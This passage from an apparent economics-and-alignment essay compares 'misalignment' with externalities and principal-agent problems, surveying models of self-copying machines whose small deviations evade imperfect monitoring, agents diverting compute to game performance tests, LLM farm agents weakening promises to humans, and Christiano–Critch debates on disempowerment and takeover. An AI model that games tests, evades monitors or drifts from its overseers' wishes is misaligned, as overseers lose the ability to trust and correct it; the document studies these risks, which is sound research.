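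This argument is a useful reply to anyone who thinks that compensating workers interferes with an otherwise efficient market. But it makes "market failure" so broad that almost all inequality would count, since nobody can insure before birth against being born poor, disabled or untalented either. Critics who complain that "misalignment" covers too much should make the same complaint about this use of "market failure". It is clearer to call the farm economy efficient and unjust.

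Economists have also proposed specific ways to share the gains. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) divides workers into three groups. Wages fall for workers whom AI can replace, such as routine programmers, even as total output grows. Wages grow faster than output for people who help build AI, and at the same rate as output for others, such as nurses. A tax on the AI builders can pay for transfers that leave every group better off than before AI.

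If the aim is only to restore what replaced workers used to consume, the tax rate needed on builders first rises and then falls. Suppose there are equal numbers of builders and replaced workers. Early on, a replaced worker has lost 5 and a builder earns 100, so the tax must be 5 percent. Later the loss is 30 and the builder earns 150, so the tax must be 20 percent. When the loss is 40 and the builder earns 400, 10 percent is enough. If the aim is for replaced workers to share equally in the growth, the rate has to keep rising. The model assumes that people work the same amount whatever the tax, which makes redistribution look easier than it is.

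Jackson and Kanik call these taxes Pareto-improving, but only compared with the world before AI. The builders are worse off with the tax than they would be in an AI economy without it. A government that already has AI therefore can't use the Pareto criterion to decide whether to introduce the tax.

In a more extreme future where AI can do every job, the source of the money matters more. Growiec and colleagues expect nearly all income to eventually go to the owners of physical capital, such as computing hardware and robots, because AI software will be plentiful and hardware scarce. A tax on the use of AI models could reduce inequality at first, when ownership of AI is highly concentrated. Later it would raise almost nothing relative to the size of the economy, because income from software would be a shrinking share of the total. They recommend taxing capital to fund a basic income that grows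 with it, or giving everyone a share of the capital directly. If people could sell or accumulate these shares, ownership would become concentrated again.

Korinek and Stiglitz are more optimistic about the cost. If the gains go to land, a government can tax them without discouraging production, because the amount of land stays the same whatever the tax. But if a government taxes robots and computing hardware, investors can build fewer of them or move them to another country, which is why Growiec and colleagues think capital taxes may require international cooperation. The cost of preventing such an outcome therefore depends partly on which resource turns out to be scarce.

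The concepts of externality and market failure are therefore too narrow to describe what is wrong with the farm, but welfare economists can describe it and work out which taxes would help. Growiec and colleagues deliberately leave open how much inequality a society should accept. Anyone who calls the farm misaligned also has to make that judgment when deciding what counts as a human interest.

### Who does the buying, and whose welfare counts

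The reply from distribution still assumes that people know what they want and that markets respond to it. In *Post-AGI Economies*, Perrier argues that the first welfare theorem assumes that people's preferences are fixed, that the person who chooses is the one whose welfare matters, and that everyone agrees on who counts. AI could undermine all three assumptions.

The proof of the theorem assumes that Ann buys what she likes best among the things she can afford. Suppose an AI agent shops for her and chooses between two baskets at the same price using a score it learned from her past feedback.

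| Basket | Ann's welfare | The agent's score | Agent's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 9 | −1 |
| B | 7 | 10 | +3 |

The agent buys basket B, and Ann loses 3 units of welfare. Every market can be in balance, with nothing unsold, even though she could have afforded a better basket. Perrier calls the gap between the agent's score and the principal's welfare *delegation divergence* (the last column of the table). Ann's loss can't exceed the divergence for the basket the agent bought minus the divergence for her best basket, which is 4 here. If the divergence is never more than 3 in either direction, she can't lose more than 6. This calculation makes sense only if the score and welfare are measured on the same scale, which is hard to arrange outside an example.

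When one AI agent delegates to another, their errors add up. If Ann's agent overrates a basket by 1 and passes the order to a second agent that overrates it by another 2, the final error is 3. Errors in opposite directions can cancel.

Perrier acknowledges that this is a principal-agent problem, and the suggested remedies, including audits, liability and disclosure of how the agent scores its choices, are also familiar. In Perrier's view, AI changes how often such problems occur and how large they are. Economists don't need a new term for the problem, but those who treat delegation as a minor complication may need to put it at the center of their models.

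Whether an outcome is efficient depends on whose welfare counts, which is hard to decide. Suppose that AI systems own the power stations in a future economy and use all the electricity for their own projects, leaving none for people. If only people count, the outcome is inefficient, because giving them some electricity would help them and hurt nobody whose welfare counts. If the AI systems count as well, the outcome may be efficient, because they would lose whatever electricity people gained.

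Perrier doesn't claim that any present AI has welfare, and asks only that someone decide whose welfare counts before trade begins. The formal model separates the ability to make decisions from having welfare, so an AI system could be a powerful trader without anyone having to count its losses. But economists can't determine whose welfare counts by studying prices. They would have to take the answer from philosophy or politics, and so would anyone who says that the economy in the dark is misaligned.

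Korinek and Stiglitz describe a policy that can't be judged just by deciding whose preferences count. They worry that autonomous AI systems would outbid people for land and energy, and that people would sell because the AI systems offered more or because people were less patient. They suggest that society might forbid such sales and keep a kind of "reservation" for humans. Someone who judges only by present preferences should object to the ban, even if the AI buyer's preferences don't count, because it stops a human owner from making a sale she wants. A defender of the ban would have to appeal to her descendants, who have no say in the sale, or argue that she will regret selling.

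### Products that change what people want

In Perrier's other main example, a company sells a useful service and also uses AI to influence its customers' attention and desires. Suppose Ben used to value an evening with friends at 10 and an evening with an AI companion at 6. The companion's maker trains it to be as appealing as possible, and after a few months Ben values an evening with the companion at 8 and one with friends at 4, so he now spends his evenings with the companion.

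| | Evening with friends | Evening with the AI companion | Effect of switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben's earlier preferences | 10 | 6 | Loses 4 |
| Ben's later preferences | 4 | 8 | Gains 4 |

The market gives Ben exactly what he now wants, but he is worse off by his earlier preferences. Perrier classifies such influence as an externality and suggests a corrective charge based on its effect on the person's welfare. Setting that charge requires first deciding which preferences count, because it should be 4 under the earlier ones, while under the later ones there is no harm to charge for.

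Economists can measure the damage from factory smoke by what clean air is worth to Ann, because the smoke doesn't change how much she values it. In a later paper about the second welfare theorem, Perrier writes that manipulation is different because "the affected party is the very thing used to evaluate welfare". This is the strongest reason to think "externality" is the wrong word for some effects of AI. The word describes the cause correctly, but economists can't measure the harm in the usual way.

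Perrier proposes that welfare should depend on how people came to want something, as well as on what they get. A desire created through manipulation then counts for less than one a person formed freely. Perrier allows for desires that change through learning or public information. The proposal works well in extreme cases, such as a company secretly exploiting a customer's loneliness. It is much less clear how to treat an AI tutor that deliberately gives a student a taste for opera, which she didn't choose to acquire but may be glad of for the rest of her life.

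The second welfare theorem has the same problem. If a company changes people's preferences after they receive a government transfer but before they spend it, they will no longer buy what the government planned for. Suppose a basic income is meant to cover Ben's rent, food and evenings out, but the companion's maker persuades him to spend it all on upgrades. The government has then paid the full transfer without achieving the outcome that justified it.

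Money also can't replace everything people may lose. Perrier considers rights for which no quantity of goods would be fair compensation. These may include the right to vote and some of people's influence over governments and culture. If an outcome depends on such a right, a government has to protect the right itself.

Further conditions concern AI systems whose own welfare might count. An AI system might prefer one thing in one setting and the opposite in another, so no single ranking explains its choices. Perrier calls this *economic preference superposition*, and someone would have to decide which ranking to use. It might also rewrite its own goals, or copy itself and so change the number of parties whose welfare the government has to consider. Perrier offers this as a hypothesis about very advanced systems.

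These results don't prove that redistribution will fail. Perrier shows that the standard proof of the second theorem breaks down unless the conditions hold, but leaves open whether a government could reach the same outcome by other means, such as handing out food directly, as on the farm. Similarly, if one of the revised first theorem's conditions fails, the outcome may still be efficient, but the balance of markets no longer proves that it is.

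Economists have long studied preferences that change and choices that don't reflect people's interests, but they have no agreed way to choose between Ben's earlier and later preferences. Alignment researchers don't have one either. If an AI is aligned when it does what its user wants, then a companion that changes what Ben wants and then provides it counts as aligned. Calling the whole industry misaligned requires a view of what is good for Ben that doesn't depend on his present wishes.

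When earlier and later preferences agree, though, nobody has to choose between them. If the companion also ruins Ben's sleep and he hates that as much as ever, he is worse off in that respect by either standard. Starvation is also bad by either standard, because almost nobody would come to want it. AI's effects are hardest to judge in friendship, work and culture, where people's wishes may change along with their lives.

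## Markets in which AI agents have objectives of their own

The companion that changes what Ben wants is still a product, and its maker chose its objective. Unlike the layoff model, several recent models treat AI agents as producers whose objectives differ from their owners'. In some of these models, objectives spread when they help an agent make more copies of itself.

Mistakes by AI agents need not distort prices in a large market. According to *An Economy of AI Agents*, they cancel out if they are independent and average zero. Selection is a reason to expect that they won't average zero, because errors that lead an agent to make more copies of itself gradually replace errors that lead it to make fewer. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argued that AI systems will eventually meet the conditions for natural selection, which are variation, inheritance and differences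 in how fast variants spread.

### Machines that build machines

Ely and Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether markets can stop this process. In their model, machines turn electricity into output, and each machine's software determines how much of the output becomes new machines and how much becomes goods for people. Each new machine runs a copy of that software. Machines last one round, so in a balanced economy each makes one replacement. People still control the electricity and can unplug any machine.

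Suppose an efficient machine produces 3 units of output, one new machine and 2 units of goods, and each unit sells for 1. The firm pays 1 for the machine and 2 for electricity, so it breaks even, as firms do when others can freely enter the market. A copying error then creates a machine that makes 1.2 machines and 1.8 units of goods. If nobody intervenes, its descendants multiply by 1.2 every round, and people get less and less of the output.

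If buyers can read the software, the market can stop this by pricing machines of the deviant type at zero. A firm that ran one would then earn 1.8 from goods and pay 2 for electricity, so it leaves the machine unplugged and the type dies out. Ely and Szentes prove that such an equilibrium exists, and that with full transparency every equilibrium is efficient. But transparency doesn't guarantee the right prices. If deviant machines also sold for 1, a firm that ran one would break even like every other firm, and the type would spread.

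If buyers can't tell machines apart, all machines sell at one price, and the economy has two equilibria. One is efficient but unstable, because any machine that makes more than one copy of itself outgrows the rest. In the other, machines have multiplied until each has only enough electricity to replace itself, so they make nothing else and people consume nothing. This outcome is stable because no new type of machine can grow faster.

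### Why small deviations escape the price signal

Ely and Szentes's main result concerns the case in between, where buyers see a slightly inaccurate record of how many copies each machine made. They prove that however small the inaccuracy, the only stable equilibrium is the one in which people consume nothing, so a nearly accurate record works much worse than a perfect one.

Suppose, for example, that the record can be off by up to 0.1 in either direction, and that the probability of an error falls linearly with its size, reaching zero at 0.1. An efficient machine's record then never exceeds 1.1. Suppose also that buyers scrap all the copies from any machine whose record exceeds 1.1.

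| Copies a machine makes | Chance that its record exceeds 1.1 | Average number of copies that survive |
|---|---|---|
| 1.001 | 0.005% | 1.00095 |
| 1.01 | 0.5% | 1.005 |
| 1.05 | 12.5% | 0.92 |

Buyers eliminate the large deviation, but the two small ones spread. Halving a deviation halves its advantage but quarters its risk of detection, so a small enough deviation always has a net advantage. A machine that makes *h* copies leaves *h* × *G*(1 + *a* − *h*) survivors, where *a* is the largest possible error and *G*(*x*) is the chance that the error is below *x*. As *h* rises from 1, the number of survivors increases at first, because errors close to the maximum almost never happen and *G*(1 + *a* − *h*) therefore barely falls.

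If every error up to 0.1 were equally likely, a machine making 1.01 copies would exceed the limit 5 percent of the time and leave only 0.96 survivors on average, so scrapping would stop small deviations too. Ely and Szentes rule this case out by assuming that the probability of an error changes smoothly, which is plausible for most measurements.

The theorem also doesn't cover how long the collapse would take. In the example, the fastest-growing deviation needs about 140 rounds to double its share. With a record ten times as accurate, it needs about 14,000. Growth that slow would hardly matter for machines replaced once a year, but software that copied itself every hour would complete 14,000 rounds in about 19 months. Better monitoring can therefore delay the collapse a great deal even if it can't make the efficient outcome stable.

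Firms in the model also can't modify the software. A real firm could install a trusted original on each new machine, so copying errors wouldn't accumulate. The danger is greater where each generation of AI helps train the next, because there is no fixed original to restore.

The collapse requires hidden information, because full transparency prevents it, but hidden information alone doesn't cause it. Even when buyers know nothing about the software, the efficient outcome remains an equilibrium, and it would last if machines never varied. The efficient outcome fails because machines pass on their variations and buyers can't see them.

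### The farming game

In Ely and Szentes's model, humans control the electricity supply. Chassang (2026), in *Interactive Alignment*, removes human control and asks whether AI agents could keep one another aligned. In the model, some agents grow barley and others grow hops, and a barley farmer and a hops farmer must trade to make beer. Each agent then decides how much of its beer to send to humans and how much to invest in acquiring more farms. Some farms die in each round, and new ones go to existing farmers in proportion to what they invested.

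Sharing puts an agent at a disadvantage in this game, because one that sends half its beer to humans invests half as much as a selfish one. If every farm were replaced each round, the ratio of selfish agents to sharing ones would double each time, and selfish agents would go from 1 in 100 to a majority after seven rounds. Humans own and produce nothing here, so they are in the same position as the landless on the efficient farm where people starved, and economists would call their loss a problem of distribution.

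Agents can defend themselves against selfish agents because all agents need trading partners and can read each other's *constitutions*, the written principles that guide an agent's choices. The simplest defense is to refuse to trade with agents that don't share. But an agent that shares and trades with everyone does just as well as one that enforces this rule, so enforcement can fade and selfish agents can then spread. A second rule, against trading with agents that don't enforce the first, has the same weakness. Chassang proves that any finite chain of such rules can fail, starting with the last rule, because no further rule protects it.

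A recursive rule closes this gap by requiring partners to have the same rule, including this requirement. Any agent that weakens the rule loses its trading partners, so a few deviants can't spread. But if these enforcers send half their beer to humans, they must make up more than two thirds of the population to grow faster than selfish agents, who can trade with each other and keep everything.

With ten farms, a single selfish mutant has about a 2.6 percent chance of taking over a population of enforcers, while a single enforcer has about a 0.005 percent chance of taking over a selfish population. As a result, if mutations keep occurring but are rare and equally likely in both directions, all ten farms are enforcers only about 0.2 percent of the time in the long run. That share approaches zero as the number of farms grows.

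Chassang's solution is *pragmatic enforcement*. Pragmatic agents share their beer with humans and exclude others from trade only when they are a large majority. When they are in the minority, they trade with everyone and keep their beer. As a result, they are never at a disadvantage, and in the long run the population is entirely pragmatic at least half of the time. This result is for a population with only two types, but computer calculations with a third type agree with it.

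Chassang also ran a simulation in which a language model made the decisions for 100 farms over 100 rounds. Each starting constitution was tested in ten runs, and agents revised their constitutions after every round.

| Starting constitution | Beer sent to humans | Share of all beer | Trades completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share with humans | 2,371 | 14% | 99% |
| Also refuse partners who don't share | 3,412 | 22% | 92% |
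| Also require partners to have the same rule | 3,472 | 27% | 76% |
| Enforce pragmatically | 4,334 | 33% | 77% |

The order matches the theory, but sharing declined under all four constitutions. Under the first three, it averaged about 6 percent of the beer in the last 20 rounds. The recursive rule gave humans a larger share but hardly any more beer, because the agents rejected so many trades that they made less of it. Few agents made their constitutions openly selfish. Instead, they weakened their promises to humans, added conditions, or replaced the promises with notes about which seeds grew best.

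These last changes might have occurred without selection. Agents were prompted to record what they had learned, a constitution could hold only ten principles, and each round a farm had a 25 percent chance of having one principle rewritten. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), in which language-model agents compete at arithmetic problems, includes a control without market incentives to separate the effect of selection from that of random changes. A similar control on the farms would show how much of the decline was due to competition.

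The most successful rule also raises a problem for tests of individual alignment. In the theoretical version, a pragmatic agent placed among selfish ones gives humans nothing, so an evaluator who tested it there would call it misaligned. An agent that always shares would pass, even though a population that starts with such agents stops feeding humans sooner than one that starts with pragmatic agents. The model assumes that agents can read one another's real principles and need each other to produce anything. Chassang acknowledges that excluding agents from trade can't work if production becomes concentrated among a few producers.

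### Alignment that humans reward

Humans could also influence selection directly by helping the AI systems that help them. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, model this with competing *lineages*, each consisting of many AI systems that inherit the same policy. A system can spend some of its resources on serving humans or all of them on copying itself. Humans can respond with rewards in normal times and help after a failure.

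Benefits that reach every AI system equally don't favor alignment. If aligned systems make humanity richer and humans then buy more computers for everyone, the systems that contributed nothing gain just as much. Humans therefore have to reward aligned systems selectively. Suppose that a system can normally finance 100 copies of itself, that alignment reduces that number by 10, and that a human reward adds 20. If humans reward 80 percent of aligned systems and 20 percent of self-directed ones, an aligned system averages 106 copies and a self-directed one 104. At 70 and 30 percent, the averages are reversed.

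The general condition for selection to favor full alignment is *rB* ≥ *c*, where *c* is the cost of alignment and *B* the reward, both as fractions of normal growth, and *r* is the difference between the rates at which humans reward aligned and self-directed systems. In the first case, *rB* is 0.6 × 0.2, or 0.12, which exceeds the cost of 0.10, so selection favors full alignment, provided that humans also use the same rates when they help systems recover from failures. The condition resembles Hamilton's rule in biology, under which animals evolve to help relatives when the benefit, weighted by how closely they are related, exceeds the cost.

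Some alignment can survive even when rewards for it are insufficient, because copies of one system tend to fail together. *Alignment by Socialization*, a companion paper by Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), illustrates this with an example. In 80 percent of generations, only copies that complete their task reproduce, and in the other 20 percent, only copies that follow a rule of conduct do. A lineage whose copies always choose the task dies out the first time reproduction depends on following the rule. A lineage grows fastest in the long run if 80 percent of its copies choose the task and 20 percent follow the rule.

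Help after failures works the same way. Suppose a failure affects all lineages in 2 percent of generations, alignment reduces normal growth by 10 percent, and humans help only after failures. If humans restore every aligned system and no others, and AI can't restore itself, selection favors aligned behavior in 20 percent of a lineage's systems (0.02/0.10). That share falls as humans make more mistakes, and reaches zero when they restore only about 86 percent of aligned systems and 14 percent of an equally large group of self-directed ones. Even if humans make no mistakes, the share reaches zero once AI can do about a fifth as much repair itself as humans provide.

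Lo and Zhao describe three ways in which this protection could disappear. Putting resources into self-repair may protect AI lineages better than helping humans does, in which case selection switches completely to self-repair. The AI population may also grow until human help is spread too thinly to matter. Finally, people may stop checking which systems deserve help, because the burden falls only on those who check, while everyone benefits. This is an ordinary collective action problem among humans that can end alignment among AI systems.

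Lo and Zhao treat willingness to check as a trait that people inherit, so it declines over generations. A government could hire inspectors much sooner. But when inspectors make mistakes, harsh penalties can favor systems that only appear aligned or that evade inspection. Selection may also favor too little alignment for humans to survive. The model is most reassuring about AI that can't repair itself, because a decline in the human population then weakens the AI too and keeps it from driving people to extinction.

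### Agents that divert capacity

Selection takes many generations, but an agent with the wrong objective can do harm immediately. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, the economist Gabor Pinter holds the agents' objectives fixed and asks how well prices restrain the agents. In the model, a firm gives an AI agent computing capacity, which the agent divides between useful work and an unauthorized task, such as finding ways to pass a performance test without doing what the test is meant to measure. The agent values both the firm's profit and its own score on the unauthorized task. The more capacity agents divert in total, the higher the chance of a loss that destroys part of the whole economy's output.

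An agent that diverts some capacity stops at the point where

*m* × (profit from one more unit of useful work) = *ψ*/(*b*₀ + *b*).

On the left side, *m* is the fraction of profits that firms expect to keep after any common loss. The right side is the gain in score from diverting one more unit, where *b* is the amount already diverted, *ψ* is the weight the agent gives to the score, and *b*₀ determines how fast the gain shrinks. If one more unit of useful work would bring in 10 and firms expect to keep 90 percent, the left side is 9. If the gain in score is 8, the agent does the useful work. If diversion elsewhere lowers the expected fraction to 70 percent, the left side falls to 7 and the agent diverts the unit.

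But diverting capacity also lowers wages, because firms want fewer employees when they have less useful AI for them to work with. Lower wages make the remaining useful AI work more profitable, which discourages further diversion. Whether this effect or the growing risk is stronger depends on how much agents already divert, so the same economy can have several equilibria. The table shows the three equilibria in one of Pinter's examples, with output set to 100 when no agent diverts capacity.

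| Capacity diverted | Output before any loss | Chance of a common loss | Expected human consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 99 | 14% | 86 |
| 35% | 92 | 83% | 16 |
| 87% | 66 | 99% | 1.5 |

Small errors in agents' expectations tend to shrink at the first and last equilibria and grow at the middle one. The example is extreme because a common loss destroys 99 percent of output. When Pinter asked four language models for plausible numbers, all twelve sets of central estimates gave a single equilibrium, with 1 to 7 percent of capacity diverted and a loss probability of at most 1.3 percent. Language models' opinions are weak evidence about how AI agents behave, but they show that the bad equilibrium requires unusual conditions.

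The feedback also depends on the assumption that a common loss reduces profits proportionally more than it reduces the agent's score. If both fell in the same proportion, a higher risk would no longer encourage diversion.

### Too much AI, or too little

Firms in this model also choose how much AI capacity to install. Each firm foresees what its own agent will do but treats wages and the common risk as given, so it overlooks three effects that arise when all firms expand together.

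| Effect | What happens | Size per unit of capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Wages rise, so useful AI work pays less and agents divert more | *β*(*k*⁰ − *μ*) |
| Incentive | The risk rises, so firms expect to keep less profit and agents divert more | *β*(*k* − *k*⁰) |
| Direct risk | More diversion makes a common loss more likely | *βq*′*x* ln *ρ* |

Here *μ* is the return a firm expects, as a fraction of output. If all firms expand, output actually rises by the fraction *k*⁰ when the risk stays fixed and by *k* when it doesn't. The weight people give to the future is *β*, the extra diversion is *x*, *q*′ is how strongly diversion raises the risk, and *ρ* is the fraction of income that survives a loss. The logarithm of *ρ* is negative because *ρ* is less than 1.

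In the low-diversion equilibrium, all three effects reduce welfare, so firms install too much AI. In one of Pinter's examples, the last bit of capacity lowers people's welfare by 0.200 and raises it by only 0.141, and they would be best off with 14 percent less capacity.

This apparent case for taxing AI capacity may not hold with two sectors. Suppose consumers buy products that combine software and devices, and the software agent diverts much of its capacity while the device agent diverts almost none. If device makers install more AI, they produce more devices. Software then becomes scarcer relative to devices and its price rises, so useful work on software pays better and the software agent diverts less. The next table shows the effects of a small charge on capacity in Pinter's two-sector example, per unit of charge.

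| | Charge on software | Charge on devices | Same charge on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software capacity | −0.440 | +0.021 | −0.419 |
| Device capacity | +0.019 | −0.484 | −0.465 |
| Total diversion | −0.279 | +0.024 | −0.256 |
| Human welfare | +0.029 | −0.007 | +0.022 |

The charge on devices lowers welfare because it shrinks the sector that was restraining the software agent. A regulator who knew only that AI capacity has harmful side effects could easily tax the wrong sector. A common charge is safer, and it raised welfare in all 27 variations that Pinter tried. The two-sector exception disappears if consumers can easily replace software with devices.

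The tax in the layoff model fell on the harmful act itself. Here the harmful act is diversion, but the charge falls on capacity, which agents may use well or badly. A firm could instead spend money on checking its agent's work, which lowers the weight the agent gives to its own score. Pinter finds that more checking alone doesn't always raise welfare, since it makes useful AI more plentiful and pushes up wages. He also finds that moving a little money from capacity to checking does raise welfare. This remedy changes the agent's objective, and someone thinking only about pricing side effects might overlook it.

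### Separating misalignment from externality

Pinter's model makes it possible to remove one cause at a time.

| Change to the one-sector model | Do agents still divert capacity? | Do firms still install too much AI? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes |
| Agents get nothing from the score | No | No |
| The common risk is fixed | Yes | Yes, because of wages |
| The common risk is fixed, and firms hire workers before agents choose | Yes | No |

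In the second row, the agents are aligned with their owners and the harm disappears. In the third row, diversion no longer raises the common risk, which removes the risk externality. Agents still waste their owners' capacity, and would divert about 1.4 percent of it in the earlier example if the common risk were fixed at zero. The last row also removes the price effect. A firm that hires first knows that extra employees will make useful AI work more valuable, so its expected return matches the return to society. The remaining diversion is a problem between each owner and its agent. The layoff model is the opposite case, with an externality but no misaligned AI.

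"Misalignment" therefore describes a problem in this model that "externality" cannot. "Hidden information" doesn't describe it either, because the owner knows exactly what the agent wants but cannot enforce how it uses the capacity. Economists do have an equivalent term, the principal-agent problem. As Brennan and colleagues point out, Kerr described in 1975 how organizations reward one kind of behavior while hoping for another. Pinter extends this problem to a whole economy and shows that prices can make it better or worse.

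### Misaligned agents or a misaligned system

The agents in Pinter's model are individually misaligned, since each puts weight on a score its owner doesn't care about. How much they act on that score depends on the system. If *ψ* in the three-equilibria example falls from 0.023 to 0.018, zero diversion becomes an equilibrium. But if the same agents expect a lot of diversion, they divert about 79 percent of capacity, which is also an equilibrium. A developer who tested one agent while the others behaved well would find nothing wrong.

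This is a coordination failure in the strict sense, because the agents also do much worse by their own objective in the second equilibrium (about 0.05, versus 0.6 in the first). As with the booking protocol, a believable announcement alone could in principle fix it, without changing any agent's objective. Economists can describe all of this with their existing terms.

The selection models support a stronger claim, that causes in the system can produce a population of misaligned individuals. Every agent on the farms starts out aligned, and every machine in the machine economy starts out efficient. Misaligned agents then appear through small changes and spread because the economy rewards them. This reverses the usual picture, in which aligned agents form a misaligned group.

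Standard welfare theory takes objectives as given, so it explains little about this process. "Selection", an idea economists already apply to competing firms, is a more exact term for the cause than "misalignment". "Misalignment" is still useful for describing the result, which is agents that no longer serve people.

A Pigouvian tax works on firms that calculate their costs and change their plans in response. Chassang's agents follow inherited principles and don't respond to the threat of a penalty, so a tax would help only if it slowed the growth of selfish agents relative to the others. The remedies in these models determine which agents multiply, through low prices for machines that copy themselves too much, refusal to trade, or selective help from humans.

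So far, the evidence for this cause consists of theorems and one small simulation. Chassang sees a partial parallel in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, where ideas spread from agent to agent but the agents didn't copy themselves. To test whether selection affects AI objectives in real markets, researchers would need to track successive versions of commercial agents and check whether the versions that firms copy most serve their users least.

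## Whether anything is left once every AI serves its user

The models of selection and diverted capacity all include AI agents that fail to serve people. Suppose developers have solved individual alignment, so every AI does what its user wants and continues to. If the only harm left is ordinary coordination failure, economists already have the terms for it, which supports the redundancy view. Researchers have argued since 2021 about whether that is the only harm left, partly because they disagree about how much an AI has to do for its user before it counts as aligned.

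### Christiano and Critch

In Critch's story of the Production Web, automated companies compete until people die out. Christiano replied that good individual alignment would basically prevent this. An AI that served a company's shareholders would still automate the company and produce as much as it could, but it would then spend the proceeds on what the shareholders wanted, including air to breathe. If oxygen ran short, it would work as hard to secure oxygen as to secure electricity for the factories. Christiano concluded that the AI systems in the story are very misaligned, because they have the knowledge to serve their owners much better but don't try to.

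Christiano also expects reasonably aligned AI systems to face much the same coordination problems as people do, so he would rather improve coordination among existing people and institutions than study cooperation among AI agents. Critch accepted parts of this comparison but holds that the problem for AI systems is different in kind, or is tied to existential risk in a distinctive way. He summarized his view as "Failing to cooperate on alignment is the problem," and denied thinking that cooperation by itself is the problem.

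Critch is worried mainly because he expects companies to stop improving an AI system's reliability once it is good enough to protect the owner's competitive advantage. An economy that keeps people alive may need a higher standard, which no single owner has a reason to pay for.

His example is a company run by an automated chief executive. At first the AI meets the board regularly to check that its decisions match what the board wants. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to act without them. The AI may warn that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to go ahead. Every company's board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they fail to reach an agreement, which antitrust law makes harder. Critch calls this AI highly aligned because it followed instructions. Christiano calls it a paradigm case of misalignment because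 it keeps the board happy from day to day while drifting away from what the board really wants.

Critch accepted the word "misaligned", though he would have said "imperfectly aligned". He thinks of alignment as a matter of degree and warns against treating a number close to 1 as if it were 1. For instance, an AI that gets 99.99 percent of its decisions right has about a 37 percent chance of getting 10,000 in a row right. That doesn't show that the errors push in one direction or that the owner can't correct them. Christiano was happy to talk about degrees, and he claims that the story is dangerous exactly to the degree that its AI systems are misaligned.

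Christiano then published his own story, *Another (outer) alignment failure story*. Each machine in it looks for plans that people will judge good in hindsight, and some machines end up seizing the cameras to make them show happy pictures. No machine in the story tries to help people and fails because of what the others do. One reader thought both stories needed poor alignment and poor coordination, and that a big improvement in either would make them implausible. Critch agreed. This is a large concession, because it means the Production Web does not show what happens after individual alignment is solved.

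Christiano conceded that an aligned AI isn't automatically good at bargaining, and that AI creates or worsens existential risks other than misalignment. Critch said that better alignment would complement better cooperation, and that he wasn't asking alignment researchers to change jobs. Much of their remaining disagreement was about where one more researcher would do the most good.

### What it costs to keep people in charge

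They also disagreed about how much of an advantage a company or country gains by neglecting human interests. Christiano thinks the advantage is tiny. In his example, owners save 99 percent of their income on average, but one owner saves 95 percent and spends the rest on living well. Christiano estimates that by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold, her share will have fallen by about half. (Under simple continuous compounding, the loss is nearer a third.) She would still be at least 5,000 times richer than when she started.

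The result depends on how much she saves, however. An owner who saved at today's global rate of about 25 percent while everyone else saved everything would end up ten times richer, but her share of the economy would shrink to a thousandth of what it was. Kulveit and colleagues would call this relative disempowerment. Her AI could be perfectly loyal throughout, and the cause would be her own spending rather than an externality or a misaligned AI.

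Critch agreed that supporting people takes few resources in the long run, but he fears that in the early years a group that cares only about growth might pull ahead and its rivals might copy it. He expects the parts of each society that maximize production to cooperate with one another and overwhelm the rest. Christiano asked for an example. He argued that an American manufacturer that gave its know-how to Chinese competitors would fall behind one that charged for it, so competition should select against this sort of cooperation. Critch answered that two automated monopolies might agree to charge each other less when both gained. But companies that serve their shareholders could make the same deal, so the example doesn't explain why companies that care only about growth would win.

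Another participant thought that governments would step in. A few powers account for a large share of the world's output and an even larger share of its AI industry, and they have regulated companies and invaded small countries over much smaller threats than human extinction. If their leaders had honest AI advisers, they would learn that an unregulated race was going to kill them too, and there are few enough of them that they could make a deal. Critch still saw a 10 percent or greater chance of a race between cultures ending in extinction this century.

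Another comment described how loyal AI could still start a war. Two governments let AI systems run their defense. The systems are poor at bargaining, sincerely advise their leaders to make automatic threats, and then have to carry them out. Someone replied that an AI capable enough to be trusted with nuclear weapons should also be able to forecast that danger. In both comments, competence matters as much as loyalty, and solving alignment doesn't guarantee competence.

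### Advisers and representatives

The dispute resumed in 2025, when Kulveit and colleagues argued that people could gradually lose their influence even if each AI did what its developers intended. The blogger Zvi welcomed the paper in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* and said he knew of no good solution. A reader of his post disagreed, arguing that an AI that truly acts as an extension of its user makes the user more capable. The reader compared such an AI to prosthetic legs rather than to someone who carries you around.

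In *The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse" (or gradual disempowerment)*, Greenblatt (2025) proposes making AI that serves its user widely available. Developers would have to give outside companies enough access to their models to align those models with individual users. In the forum debates, Greenblatt argued that people with aligned AI would ask it what a proposed arrangement would lead to and reject any that would take away their power. They wouldn't need to cooperate, because shareholders, directors and officials only have to want to keep what they have.

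One of the paper's authors replied that even fully aligned AI representatives might fail to solve people's collective action problems. The author was uncertain, and said it depends on whether these problems get easier or harder as everyone gets smarter together. AI diplomats might end an arms race between small states, but they might also compete to commit to threats first, or reject a complicated treaty for fear that it would eventually leave their own side powerless.

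The same author offered an analogy in which monkeys own a valuable forest next to a city. Some humans represent the monkeys faithfully, but other people and companies in the city look after themselves and grow richer. They bid for the forest and the government taxes it, until even monkeys with investments have to sell the land and then go broke paying rent.

The two examples describe different problems. The arms race is a collective action problem, so if only problems of that kind remain, the redundancy view is right. The monkeys have a distribution problem, made worse by a government that doesn't serve them. A good adviser would tell them not to sell, but this advice wouldn't help if they couldn't pay the tax. Economists can describe this problem too, although not as a market failure.

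Another defender of the thesis proposed a simple model in which two teams, each made up of people and AI, compete, and whichever is more powerful after a week survives. Team A asks its AI for as much power as possible. Team B asks for the same but insists that its people stay in charge. The defender predicts that Team A will win and that its people will no longer be in control.

Greenblatt replied that B's AI could gather power just as A's could and let the people decide later how to use it. Until then, B only has to keep its people alive, and he puts the cost of feeding everyone on Earth at about 1 percent of world output. Another commenter correctly objected that a comfortable life costs far more than food, but the percentage would fall as output grew.

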